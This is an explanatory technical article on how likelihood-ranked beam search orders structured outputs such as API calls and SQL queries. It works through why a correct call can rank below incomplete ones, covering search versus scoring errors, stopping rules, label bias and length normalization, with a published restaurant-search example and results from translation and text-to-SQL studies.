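# Why likelihood-ranked beam search can place a correct structured output far down the candidate list

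## How beam search ranks structured outputs

Beam search generates text from a language model by building several candidates at once, dropping the less probable ones as they grow, and returning the rest as a list with the most probable first. It dates from speech recognition in the 1970s and later became standard in machine translation. Developers now also use it for structured outputs, meaning text that must follow a formal specification to be usable, such as a call to a web service, a JSON object (a common format for exchanging data), or an SQL database query. The order of the list matters more for these than for translations. A second-best translation is usually still readable, but a program that receives a list of calls will normally run the first one, and a call with a missing or wrong argument fails or does the wrong thing. The correct call may be further down the list, as in one documented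 restaurant search where it came fifth.

### The probability of an output

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and are called the next-token distribution. A decoding method picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a special end token.

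The probability of a whole output follows from these steps. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of decoding methods, write it as a product, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ all the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Software adds logarithms instead, because the product of a few hundred small numbers soon becomes too small for ordinary computer arithmetic:

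$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Both forms put outputs in the same order. The result, called the sequence probability or likelihood, is how often the model would write exactly this string if it drew each token at random from its next-token distribution. The formula contains no measure of whether the string is correct.

### Calls and schemas

An API call is a request from one program to another that names a function and supplies its arguments. Before a model can write one, the developer has to give it a schema that lists the functions, their required and optional arguments, and the values each argument may take. In OpenAI's interface, for instance, developers describe a function's parameters as a JSON Schema object.

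An invented weather service has two functions. `weather` returns current conditions and requires a city. `forecast` also requires a city, and has an optional `day` and an optional `unit`, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". A call to `forecast` with the unit "kelvin" breaks this schema. A call to `forecast` with only the city "Oslo" satisfies the schema but is still wrong if the user asked about tomorrow.

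### A search with beam width 2

Suppose the user asks for tomorrow's weather in Oslo. In this example, the beam width $k$, which is the number of unfinished outputs that the search carries from one step to the next, is 2. The probabilities below are illustrative. To keep the tree small, each piece of the call counts as one token, argument names are omitted, and the closing bracket also serves as the end token.

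| Step | Most probable extensions | Unfinished outputs kept | Newly finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `weather(` 0.55<br>`forecast(` 0.40 | both | none |
| 2 | `forecast(Oslo` 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36<br>`weather(Oslo` 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275<br>`weather(Norway` 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 | `forecast(Oslo`<br>`weather(Oslo` | none |
| 3 | `forecast(Oslo, tomorrow` 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.27<br>`weather(Oslo)` 0.275 × 0.60 = 0.165<br>`weather(Oslo, tomorrow` 0.275 × 0.40 = 0.11<br>`forecast(Oslo)` 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09 | `forecast(Oslo, tomorrow`<br>`weather(Oslo, tomorrow` | `weather(Oslo)` |
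| 4 | `forecast(Oslo, tomorrow)` 0.27 × 0.90 = 0.243<br>`weather(Oslo, tomorrow)` 0.11 × 0.90 = 0.099 | search stops | `forecast(Oslo, tomorrow)` |

At each step, the search extends every output in the beam with every possible token, multiplies the probabilities, and goes through the results from most to least probable. In step 3, the second entry, `weather(Oslo)`, is complete, so the search moves it to a separate store of finished candidates and continues down the list until the beam again has two unfinished outputs. It stops before reaching `forecast(Oslo)`, which is discarded. The search ends in step 4, when a second finished candidate enters the store. In this example, the candidate list correctly ranks `forecast(Oslo, tomorrow)` first, at 0.243, and `weather(Oslo)` second, at 0.165.

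The list may not contain the two most probable outputs, though. In step 2 the search dropped `weather(Norway`. If the closing bracket had a probability of 0.9 after that prefix, the finished call would have had a probability of 0.198 and ranked second. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026), a paper on recommender systems that generate item codes token by token, gives the general rule that once the search removes a prefix, no later token or final ranking step can recover any item that begins with it.

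The stopping rule also affects the list. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) calls the rule used above "first come, first served". The search ends as soon as $k$ candidates have finished and discards any still in progress. The most common software libraries use this rule, but researchers often assumed a different version, in which finished candidates stay in the beam, compete with unfinished ones, and can still drop out. That version stops only when every candidate in the beam is finished. The two versions return the same list on the small tree, but they can differ on real tasks. In one test of news summarization, first come, first served scored 34.4 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, and the other version scored 33.1. In translation, the other version was level or slightly ahead. The paper also proposes a "patience factor" $p$, which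 makes the search wait for $k \times p$ finished candidates. Plain beam search does not check candidates against the schema, so with $p = 1.5$ the example would have returned `weather(Oslo, tomorrow)` as a third candidate, even though `weather` takes no day.

They did not test structured outputs. Two candidate lists with the same beam width may come from searches with different stopping rules. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers a widely used open-source library, describes the stopping rule as a setting. One value ends the search once there are as many complete candidates as beams. Another continues the search until a heuristic indicates that a better candidate is very unlikely.

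### Greedy decoding and sampling

With a beam width of 1, beam search becomes greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. In the example, greedy decoding would start with `weather(`, because 0.55 is higher than 0.40, and end with `weather(Oslo)`. It would miss the more probable call because that call starts with a less probable token. The purpose of a wider beam is to find such outputs. The search aims to find the mode, the single most probable output under the model, but neither greedy decoding nor a wider beam is certain to find it.

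Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. On the tree, it would return `forecast(Oslo, tomorrow)` in about 24 of 100 attempts and `weather(Oslo)` in 16 or 17. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favor likely tokens, and as it approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. A developer can also get a likelihood-ranked list by drawing several samples and sorting them by sequence probability, but duplicates often make the list short. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. For the shorter answers, 30 to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. Beam search returns distinct strings, and they are the same on every run.

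### What counts as correct

Tests of API calls usually compare the model's call with a reference call. The function, arguments and values must match, but the order of the arguments does not matter, so `forecast(city="Oslo", day="tomorrow")` equals `forecast(day="tomorrow", city="Oslo")`. This comparison is too strict for database queries, since very different SQL queries can be equivalent. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick (2026), in *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling*, therefore run both queries and count the model's as correct if it returns the same results as the reference. Row order matters only if the reference query specifies an order. Their measure, execution accuracy, can be too lenient, because a wrong query sometimes happens to return the right rows.

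Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the first candidate in the ranked list is correct. In-list accuracy is the share for which at least one candidate in the list is correct. If the first candidate is correct for 60 of 100 prompts and at least one candidate is correct for 85 (illustrative numbers), reordering alone can raise top-1 accuracy from 60% to at most 85%.

Top-1 accuracy alone doesn't show how far down the list a correct output falls. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where an exact-match reward treats a target in second place the same as one missing from the list. It proposes instead a reward of $1/\log_2(r+1)$ for a target at rank $r$, down to rank 10. The reward is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.39 for fifth.

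A correct output can miss first place because of a search error or a scoring error. In a search error, the model gives the correct output a higher probability than the output ranked first, but the search discards it before it is complete. In a scoring error, the model gives a wrong output a higher probability than the correct one, so even a perfect search would return a wrong output. If the correct output appears in the list below a wrong one, and both are ranked by sequence probability, this is a scoring error.

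### Where likelihood-ranked lists are in use

Beam search is still common in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick tested it on 1,034 questions from the Spider benchmark, using four small Qwen2.5 models of the kind a developer might run on local hardware. They used a grammar to block invalid SQL in every test and measured the execution accuracy of the first-ranked query.

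| Model size (parameters) | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.238 | 0.245 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.351 | 0.482 | 0.502 | 0.505 |
| 3 billion | 0.445 | 0.516 | 0.549 | 0.562 |
| 7 billion | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.662 | 0.654 |

So, up to a point, more probable queries are more often correct. Most of the gain from widening the beam comes by width 4, and the largest model gains least. The study compared beam search with drawing the same number of samples, running them all, and returning a query that produced the most common result. Beam search was significantly more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none. The study covered one model family on one benchmark and measured only the top of the list, so it doesn't show how often a correct query appeared further down.

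Other text-to-SQL systems use more of the list. *CHS-SQL* (2026) applies beam search at an earlier stage, when choosing relevant tables and columns, and keeps several of the highest-scoring selections so that it misses fewer of the tables and columns it needs. *SQL-o1* (2025) uses beam search as a baseline and argues that it tends to overlook correct but improbable queries because it doesn't use the results of running them. It replaces beam search with a tree search that runs queries as it searches.

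Generative retrieval depends on the list even more. Here a model answers a search request by writing the identifiers of documents. *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes beam search, restricted to identifiers that exist, as the default way to produce the ranking. It also proves that, for some distributions, beam search always puts a relevant document first but misses many of the other relevant ones, even when the model's probabilities are perfectly accurate. This happens because the probability of a prefix is the total for all identifiers that begin with it, so a prefix shared by many mediocre documents can displace one that leads to a single good document. Recommender systems have adopted the same design, with codes for products in place of documents, and some recent work aims to speed up the search, including *Vectorizing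 the Trie* (2026) and *Speculative Decoding for Semantic-ID-Based Generative Recommendations* (2026).

The large commercial interfaces are a poor source of ranked candidate lists. Welleck and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI's interface had no beam search. Developers could still rank samples themselves if an interface returned token probabilities, but this option has become less available. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its current interface, includes a setting that adds log probabilities to the output text. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove that setting unless they turn reasoning off. They can do so with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Google announced token probabilities for Gemini models on its cloud platform in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025), but later withdrew them. J_Kvt asked about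 their absence on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that it is intended and applies to the 3.X models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's layer for accepting requests in OpenAI's format ignores requests for log probabilities and returns exactly one answer.

Anyone who wants the full ranked list generally runs an open model. vLLM, an open-source engine for running such models, includes a beam search that returns a number of candidates equal to the beam width. By default, it scores each candidate by its log probability divided by its number of tokens. This correction for length can produce a different order than ranking by log probability alone.

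## A restaurant search whose correct call came fifth

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) published the restaurant search in *FANTAstic SEquences and Where to Find Them*, as part of a small experiment on API calls. Their paper is mainly about FANTASE, a system that combines constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break a schema, with a small second model that reorders the candidates. They ran the experiment as a preliminary analysis to see what an existing model gets wrong.

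They took 100 samples from DSTC8, a dataset of conversations in which a virtual assistant calls services for a user. The model was Alpaca, an open 2023 model based on Meta's LLaMA and trained on GPT-generated examples to follow instructions. They don't give the model's size for this analysis, but the paper's main experiments use a version with 13 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a task instruction, the documentation of the relevant APIs, two worked examples and the conversation so far. Beam search with a width of 10 then produced ten candidate calls, ranked by sequence probability.

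### The five candidates

In the published example, the user asks for a burger joint, the assistant asks in which city, and the user answers Mountain View. The assistant suggests a restaurant named Eureka!. Some turns later, the user asks whether there are any other restaurants in the moderate price range, and the assistant has to search again.

The function for this is `Restaurants_1.FindRestaurants`. Its schema has two required arguments, `cuisine` and `city`, and three optional ones, `price_range`, `has_live_music` and `serves_alcohol`. The documentation lists five values for `cuisine`: Mexican, Chinese, Indian, American and Italian. Burgers are not among them, so the reference call uses "American", together with the city and the moderate price range. The model's five most probable calls had these arguments:

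| Rank | Arguments (spacing normalized) | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `price_range="moderate", city="Mountain View"` | Lacks `cuisine`, which is required |
| 2 | `cuisine="Burgers", city="Mountain View"` | "Burgers" is not a permitted value; lacks the price range the user asked for |
| 3 | `cuisine="American", city="Mountain View"` | Lacks the price range the user asked for |
| 4 | `price_range="moderate"` | Lacks `cuisine` and `city`, which are both required |
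| 5 | `cuisine="American", city="Mountain View", price_range="moderate"` | Nothing |

The fifth call gives the cuisine before the city and the reference does the reverse, but argument order does not matter.

Wang and colleagues write that all four higher-ranked candidates lack required arguments, but under their schema only candidates 1 and 4 do. Candidates 2 and 3 leave out the optional `price_range`. They are still wrong because the user's last question was about price, but a schema checker cannot detect that omission. It would reject candidate 2 only because of "Burgers".

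Candidate 3 breaks no rule. A restaurant service would accept it and return American restaurants at any price, and nothing in the response would show that the search didn't match the user's question. If a developer deleted every candidate that breaks the schema, candidate 3 would rank first and the correct call only second.

"Burgers" comes almost directly from the conversation, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains its high probability. The model could also translate the request into a permitted value, since it wrote "American" in candidates 3 and 5. (The paper's text has candidate 2 instead of 3, but its list has "American" in candidate 3.) The search therefore found both the correct value and the correct price range, but the call that combined them was less probable than four calls that did not. The paper gives only the order of the candidates, so the fifth may have been nearly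 as probable as the first or many times less probable.

### How often the correct call was outranked

The correct call was somewhere in the list of ten for 73% of the conversations and in first place for 41%. So it was in the list but below a wrong call for 32%, and missing from the list for 27%. Perfect reordering would have raised top-1 accuracy from 41% to 73% without generating any new calls.

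These figures are rough. With 100 samples, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 32% runs from about 24% to 42%. The paper's main experiments give the top-1 figure some support. On the nearly 500 conversations of the DSTC8 test set, the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca reached 40.49% with a beam width of 4 and 37.63% with greedy decoding. Even GPT-4o, a larger model, got only 51.33% of the calls right in the same test.

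Wang and colleagues also sorted the wrong top-ranked calls by type of error. Of these, 33% had a wrong argument value, 24% lacked a required argument, 19% lacked an optional argument, 14% were classed as "hallucination" and 10% had a wrong argument name. The two kinds of omission together made up 43%, more than wrong values. The first candidate in the restaurant example would count as missing a required argument.

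The paper does not define hallucination or explain how it differs from a wrong value or name. The shares add up to 100%, which suggests that each call received one label, although a call can have two faults, as candidate 2 does. The paper also does not say how many calls the percentages are based on. They would fit all 59 failures (20, 14, 11, 8 and 6 calls) if the largest share, 33.9%, was rounded down to make the total 100. They would also fit a subset of only 21 failures.

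Enforcing the rules in the API documentation would fix 42% of these errors. Another 29% require a better understanding of the conversation, and the remaining 29% require both. If candidate 3 had come first, its error would have required only a better understanding of the conversation.

This mix of errors is probably out of date for the strongest models. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, examined the failed calls of seven frontier models and found that only 2.1% broke the schema, while the rest were valid calls with wrong values. For Alpaca, two kinds of schema error alone, missing required arguments and wrong argument names, made up 34% of failures. The newer models still fail often. On NESTFUL, a benchmark of nested API calls, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since superseded, filled in only 33.4% of calls correctly when the prompt contained no examples.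 Yu and colleagues attribute such failures to arguments with several layers of data, arguments whose rules depend on other arguments, and values the model has to find in an earlier call's output.

### Telling a search error from a scoring error

When the first-ranked call is wrong, a developer can use the Optimization Verification test, described in Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), to find out whether the search or the model's probabilities are at fault. In Ng's example, a speech recognizer transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". The developer computes the model's score for both sentences. If the correct sentence has the higher score, the search failed to find it, and a wider beam may help. Otherwise, the scoring is at fault, and the developer should work on that instead.

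For an API call, the developer appends the correct call to the prompt and runs the model over the text once. The model does not generate anything in this step. It only gives the probability of each token in the call, and the developer adds up their logarithms. With $y^{*}$ for the correct call and $\hat{y}$ for the call that the search ranked first, the test is the sign of

$$\Delta = \log p(y^{*} \mid x) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

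A positive $\Delta$ means a search error. A negative one, or zero, means a scoring error.

The invented weather service illustrates both results. Greedy decoding returned `weather(Oslo)`, with a probability of 0.165, although the correct call, `forecast(Oslo, tomorrow)`, had a probability of 0.243. Here $\Delta$ is about 0.39, so this is a search error, and a beam width of 2 was enough to correct it. If the probabilities were the same but the user wanted a forecast for no particular day, `forecast(Oslo)` would be the correct call. The search with width 2 discarded this call, but its probability was only 0.09, against 0.243 for the call in first place. $\Delta$ is then about −0.99, so this is a scoring error.

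The comparison has to use the same score as the search. If the software divides log probabilities by length, as vLLM does by default, the developer has to do the same when scoring both calls. The order of the arguments also changes a call's probability. If the developer scores only the reference order and another correct order is more probable, they can mistake a search error for a scoring error.

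A correct call listed below a wrong one is always a scoring error, so the developer needs the test only when the correct call is missing from the list. In 32 of the 59 failures (54%) in the Alpaca experiment, the correct call was listed below a wrong one, so all 32 were scoring errors. The other 27 may be scoring errors or search errors, and Wang and colleagues did not report the probabilities needed to tell which.

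A perfect search could therefore have corrected at most 27 of the 59 failures. It might also have spoiled some of the 41 successes, because a wrong call that the beam discarded may have been more probable than the correct call it returned. Something similar happened on a large scale in machine translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search that always finds the most probable output. Each added token lowers an output's probability, so the search can safely abandon any unfinished translation that is already less probable than a finished one.

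Stahlberg and Byrne ran an exact search on 2,169 English sentences for translation into German. Beam search with a width of 10 had missed the model's most probable translation for 57.7% of them. But for 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty string, and switching to exact search lowered the score for overlap with human translations from 30.3 to 2.1. Stahlberg and Byrne count a search error whenever beam search misses the most probable translation, even if that translation is wrong, so their 57.7% doesn't estimate how often a better search would help.

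### The same split in database queries

Two text-to-SQL studies on the Spider benchmark give the same three-way split. *Bertrand-DR* (Kelkar, Relan and colleagues, 2020) separates cases where the correct query is first, lower in the list or missing. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (Zeng, Parthasarathi and Hakkani-Tur, 2022) reports how often the first-ranked query is correct and how often the best query in the list is. The table shows percentages of prompts, and the last two columns were calculated by subtraction.

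| Study and model | Beam width | Correct output first | Lower in the list | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Alpaca (API calls) | 10 | 41 | 32 | 27 |
| Kelkar and colleagues, GNN | 40 | 51.3 | 11.0 | 37.7 |
| Kelkar and colleagues, EditSQL | not stated | 57.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues, T5-Large | 10 | 79.4 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
| Zeng and colleagues, T5-3B | 10 | 79.3 | 8.0 | 12.7 |

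The rows are not strictly comparable. Kelkar and colleagues compared the form of the queries, while the figures from Zeng and colleagues are based on the results of running them. The T5 models had been trained on Spider and used a parser that blocked most invalid SQL during the search, whereas Alpaca was given only two examples in its prompt. Still, every model in the table ranked some correct outputs below wrong ones, and the share was largest for Alpaca.

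Zeng and colleagues also looked for search errors by widening the beam. With T5-Large, widening it from 10 to 25 lowered the accuracy of the first-ranked query from 79.4% to 79.1%. They concluded that search errors are a small part of all errors. This evidence is indirect, since a beam of 25 still discards nearly all possible queries, but Chermsirivatana and MacCormick's study of Qwen2.5 models also found little gain beyond a width of 4. With EditSQL, replacing greedy decoding with beam search raised top-1 accuracy by only a tenth of a point, to 57.7%, yet the correct query was in the list for 78.7% of the questions.

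Some search errors remained. For 23 questions, T5-Large's first-ranked query was not valid SQL. In 16 of these cases, all the other candidates were incomplete queries, and in the other seven no candidate was better, so reordering could not have helped.

Incorrect queries outranked correct ones more often when the question was difficult. Choosing the best of ten candidates would have raised T5-Large's accuracy from 91.9% to 96.0% on Spider's easiest questions and from 54.8% to 67.5% on its hardest.

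### Is fifth place typical?

Wang and colleagues do not report how the 32 outranked calls were distributed over places 2 to 10, so the restaurant search shows that a correct call can come fifth but not that this is usual. A program that could try two calls would have succeeded for 73 of the 100 conversations if all 32 had been in second place, but for about 45 if they had been spread evenly over the nine places.

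In the text-to-SQL results, T5-Large's candidate list contained a correct query for 87.1% of questions at a beam width of 10 and for 88.0% at a width of 25. A width of 10 is therefore enough to find most of the correct queries found at 25, although these figures do not show where in the ten they ranked.

Published rank distributions are rare, and the closest one comes from speech recognition. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) describes a test with 128 candidate transcripts per recording. In 964 recordings, the best candidate was more accurate than the greedy transcript. The ranking method put that candidate first in 137 of them (14.2%). Its median rank was 6, but its mean rank was 20.4 because 15.4% of these candidates ranked below 50th. In 83% of the 964 recordings, the top-ranked transcript was within one word of the best one.

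These ranks do not apply directly to API calls. The method ordered transcripts by their expected number of errors, estimated by comparing them with one another, rather than by sequence probability. The list also had many more than ten transcripts, and "best" meant the most accurate one available, which could still contain mistakes.

Another study, *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO* (Lee, Huh and colleagues, 2025), tried to move correct outputs up the list through training. Its small models rewrite a polynomial as a combination of simpler ones. They were about 90% accurate on numbers, variables and operators but close to chance on plus and minus signs. The beam therefore filled with answers that had the same structure but different signs, and the models' probabilities barely distinguished the correct one from the rest.

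Lee and colleagues trained the models further with a reward that depends on rank. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a correct answer at rank $r$ in a beam of width $w$ gets $e^{-r/w}$. With their beam width of 32, the reward for a correct answer is 0.97 in first place, 0.86 in fifth and 0.37 in last. After this training, the models were more accurate with beams up to half as wide.

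## Why leaving out an argument can raise a call's probability

In the restaurant search, the third and fifth candidates were identical up to the city. The third then closed the bracket, while the fifth, which was correct, added a comma and the price range. The model gave the fifth candidate a lower probability, which can happen even when the comma is more probable than the bracket.

### Closing the bracket or adding a comma

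To finish, the short call needs only a closing bracket. The full call needs a comma, an argument name, a value and then a bracket. It ranks higher only if

$$p(\text{comma}) \times p(\text{name}) \times p(\text{value}) \times p(\text{close}) > p(\text{close now})$$

The two calls start the same way, so the probability of their shared beginning cancels out when they are compared. Suppose the model then gives a probability of 0.40 to the bracket that ends the call and 0.60 to the comma that introduces another argument. After the comma, the right name has a probability of 0.7, the right value 0.9 and the final bracket 0.95 (all illustrative). The longer call then scores 0.60 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.359, which is less than 0.40, so the shorter call ranks first even though the model gives a 0.60 probability to another argument.

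The remaining 0.241 of the comma's probability goes to other calls: 0.18 to calls with a different name after the comma, 0.042 to calls with a different value, and 0.019 to calls that continue after the value. Some of these may also be correct, for example if they give the same arguments in another order, but the ranking scores each string separately.

Greedy decoding would have returned the full call here, because the comma is more probable than the bracket and every later token is also the most probable at its step. Beam search with a width of 2 finds both calls and ranks the wrong one first.

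If $q$ is the product of the last three probabilities on the left side (0.5985 in the example), the full call ranks above the short one only when the probability of closing now is below $q/(1+q)$, or 0.374. Between 0.374 and 0.5, continuing is more probable than closing, but the short call still ranks first. The correct call can rank even lower when two arguments can be left out. If the same probabilities apply to each argument, the call with neither has probability 0.40, the call with one has 0.151 and the call with both has 0.136, so the correct call is third at best.

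Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, trace this kind of failure to "label bias". A model that writes one token at a time must divide a total probability of 1 among the continuations of every prefix. If it gives a prefix too much probability, later tokens can't reduce it. In their toy example, a word-by-word translator turns the French *un hélicoptère* into "an autogyro". The translator gives "a" a higher probability than "an", but it splits the probability of "a" among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", while "autogyro" gets all the probability of "an". A closing bracket is like "an" because only the end of the output can follow it, while a comma is like "a" because the model must split its probability among several continuations.

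The stopping rule can also keep the correct call off the list entirely. Short calls finish first, and under the first come, first served rule that Kasai and colleagues describe, the search ends once a set number of candidates have finished, even if the full call is still incomplete. In their tests, stopping after half the usual number of finished candidates improved summaries, which should be concise, while waiting for twice the usual number improved translations.

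### Dividing by length

The usual correction is length normalization, which divides a candidate's score by its number of tokens. vLLM and the Hugging Face library both apply it by default. In the Hugging Face library, the `length_penalty` setting is an exponent on the length and defaults to 1.0. Despite the name, positive values favor longer outputs, and 0 turns the correction off.

Suppose the shared beginning in the example has 20 tokens and a log probability of −1.0. The short call adds one token. The full call adds six: the comma, two for the argument's name, two for its value and the bracket. The table also has a second pair of calls, again with illustrative numbers.

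| Call | Tokens | Log probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument missing | 21 | −1.916 | −0.091 |
| Correct | 26 | −2.024 | −0.078 |
| Correct | 26 | −2.0 | −0.077 |
| Unrequested argument added | 32 | −2.4 | −0.075 |

Length normalization puts the correct call first in the first pair, but it reverses a correct ranking in the second. There, the model assigned a probability of 0.135 to the correct call and 0.091 to the call with the extra argument.

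How far normalization favors the longer call depends partly on tokens unrelated to the argument. In the first pair, the 26-token call ranks above the 21-token one if it is at least 63% as probable. If the shared beginning had a log probability of −3.0 instead of −1.0, 39% would be enough. When a model splits its probability between several functions, or between several cities the user might mean, a call with extra arguments at the end would therefore need less relative probability to rank above the shorter one.

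### Tokens that add length at no cost

Recommender systems that write out product titles have the same problem. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Matters*, call tokens with a probability close to 1 "ghost tokens". These tokens barely change the total log probability but count toward the length, so length normalization raises the score of a title that contains them. API calls contain many such tokens. Once the model has written `serves` as the start of an argument name in the restaurant function, `_alcohol=` is nearly certain. An unrequested argument with a long name may therefore gain more from normalization than one with a short name.

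Bao and colleagues found that titles had similar lengths once they left out the ghost tokens, so they dropped length normalization. But *IGD* (2025) reports that ghost tokens still skew beam search without normalization. In *LBR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured length bias using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a beam width of 10, and a search restricted to existing titles. They sorted products into five groups by title length, each with an equal share of the test data. Ranking by total log probability recommended too many products with short titles, and dividing by length recommended too many with long ones.

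Their alternative weights each token by how much choice there was at that point. If the search allowed $|V_t|$ tokens at position $t$, the weight is $\mu_t = \log_2 |V_t|$, and the score is

$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_t \mu_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{\sum_t \mu_t}$$

When only one token is allowed, it has a weight of 0 and adds nothing to either sum. Li and colleagues tested the score with a measure that is higher when the right product ranks nearer the top of the first five. Their full system, which also adjusts how the model reads long titles, scored 0.0195 for toys, 0.0224 for office products and 0.0098 for books. Without the new score, these figures fell to 0.0130, 0.0124 and 0.0073.

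Nobody appears to have tried this on API calls. A schema gives the number of permitted argument names, and sometimes the number of permitted values, so the weights for those would be easy to compute. A free-text value such as a city is harder to handle, because almost any token is allowed and its tokens would dominate the score.

Murray and Chiang tested a simpler correction, a fixed reward $\gamma$ for every token:

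$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \gamma m$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. In the first pair in the table, the correct call wins if $\gamma$ is above 0.022. In the second, it wins if $\gamma$ is below 0.067. A reward of 0.05 would thus get both right, while full normalization gets only one right. But the range comes from invented numbers, and a real system would have to find its own. For Russian-to-English translation, Murray and Chiang's tuning arrived at values between 0.56 and 0.72, depending on the beam width. Rewards that large would put the unrequested argument first.

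Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, regard both length corrections as a patch, because translations still get worse with wider beams even when the corrections are applied. They look at how surprisal (negative log probability) is distributed over the tokens. Ending early takes one high-surprisal step and avoids several low-surprisal ones. In the bracket example, closing now has a surprisal of 0.916, while the steps of the full call have surprisals of 0.511, 0.357, 0.105 and 0.051, or 1.024 in total.

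One of their remedies penalizes every step at which the output departs from the most probable token. The penalty is the square of the difference in log probability. The bracket's log probability is 0.405 lower than the comma's, so the short call loses a further 0.164 and ends at −1.081. The full call always takes the most probable token, so it incurs no penalty and ranks higher at −1.024. Unlike length normalization, this method does not reward extra tokens. It relies on the most probable token being the right one at each step. If the bracket had been more probable than the comma, the penalty would have applied to the full call instead. Meister and colleagues tested the idea only on translation, where an exact search with such penalties did about as well as beam search.

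Averaging log probability over tokens has not made likelihood a good guide for long reasoning problems either. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search on 5,975 questions with three 7-billion-parameter models. Search gave no benefit at any width when they ranked candidates by perplexity, which is based on that average. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that wider beams left accuracy unchanged or lowered it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. These results may not carry over to API calls, which are much shorter than chains of reasoning, and the Qwen2.5 models did write better SQL with beams up to a width of 4.

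### Short and empty outputs in earlier research

Researchers first noticed the preference for short outputs in translation and dialogue systems. Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, found that it grew stronger as the beam widened. They blamed the training objective, which teaches a model to favor the correct next token at each step but does not directly require the whole correct output to outrank a shorter one. This mismatch hurts long outputs most.

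In Murray and Chiang's Russian-to-English system, widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered the score for overlap with human translations from 24.9 to 3.7. The outputs shrank from 90% to 31% of the correct length, and 37.3% of them were empty at the larger width. At a width of 1,000, the score was 25.3 with length normalization and 25.7 with the token reward.

They describe the cause as a budget. At every step, the probability of ending now limits how much log probability the rest of the output can lose before the shorter output scores higher. For one sentence about British rowers, ending immediately had a log probability of −10.1, which ranked the empty translation 622nd at the first step, so a narrow beam drops it. By the third step, however, the correct translation's log probability had fallen below −10.1, so a beam wide enough to keep the empty translation would have ranked the empty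 one higher.

Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search returned empty translations, which confirmed that the fault was in the model. For almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty. With a larger and better model, this happened for 25.8% of all sentences, about half the first model's rate. Translations were still too short when Stahlberg and Byrne required them to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, and many were only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. Similarly, a call forced to include its required arguments could still omit the optional ones.

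Exact search with length normalization was practical for roughly half of the sentences. On those, normalization raised the score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 and brought the translations to about the right length, but ordinary beam search without normalization still scored slightly higher, at 37.0.

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) extended exact search to language models with 7 billion parameters and ran it on 1,000 instructions from a public dataset. The mode, or most probable output, of the base model, LLaMA-7B, was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca, the kind of model that produced the restaurant calls, and for 7.7% with Guanaco, another LLaMA model trained on conversations. Training on complete answers therefore made empty modes much less common but did not eliminate them. For another 46 instructions, Alpaca's mode was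 a placeholder for "no output".

These empty modes have very low probabilities. Alpaca assigned the empty answer an average probability of about 2 in 100,000, so sampling would almost never produce it. It can still be the mode because the remaining probability is spread over so many answers that each gets even less. In Yoshida and colleagues' translation experiments, the empty output became less probable as the source sentence grew longer, but it was the mode more often because the number of reasonable translations grew faster than the empty output's probability fell.

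A longer output with different wording can still be more probable than a shorter one. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the best 12-token translation had a log probability of −9.60, compared with −9.77 for the best 6-token one. The empty translation was more probable than both, at −7.91.

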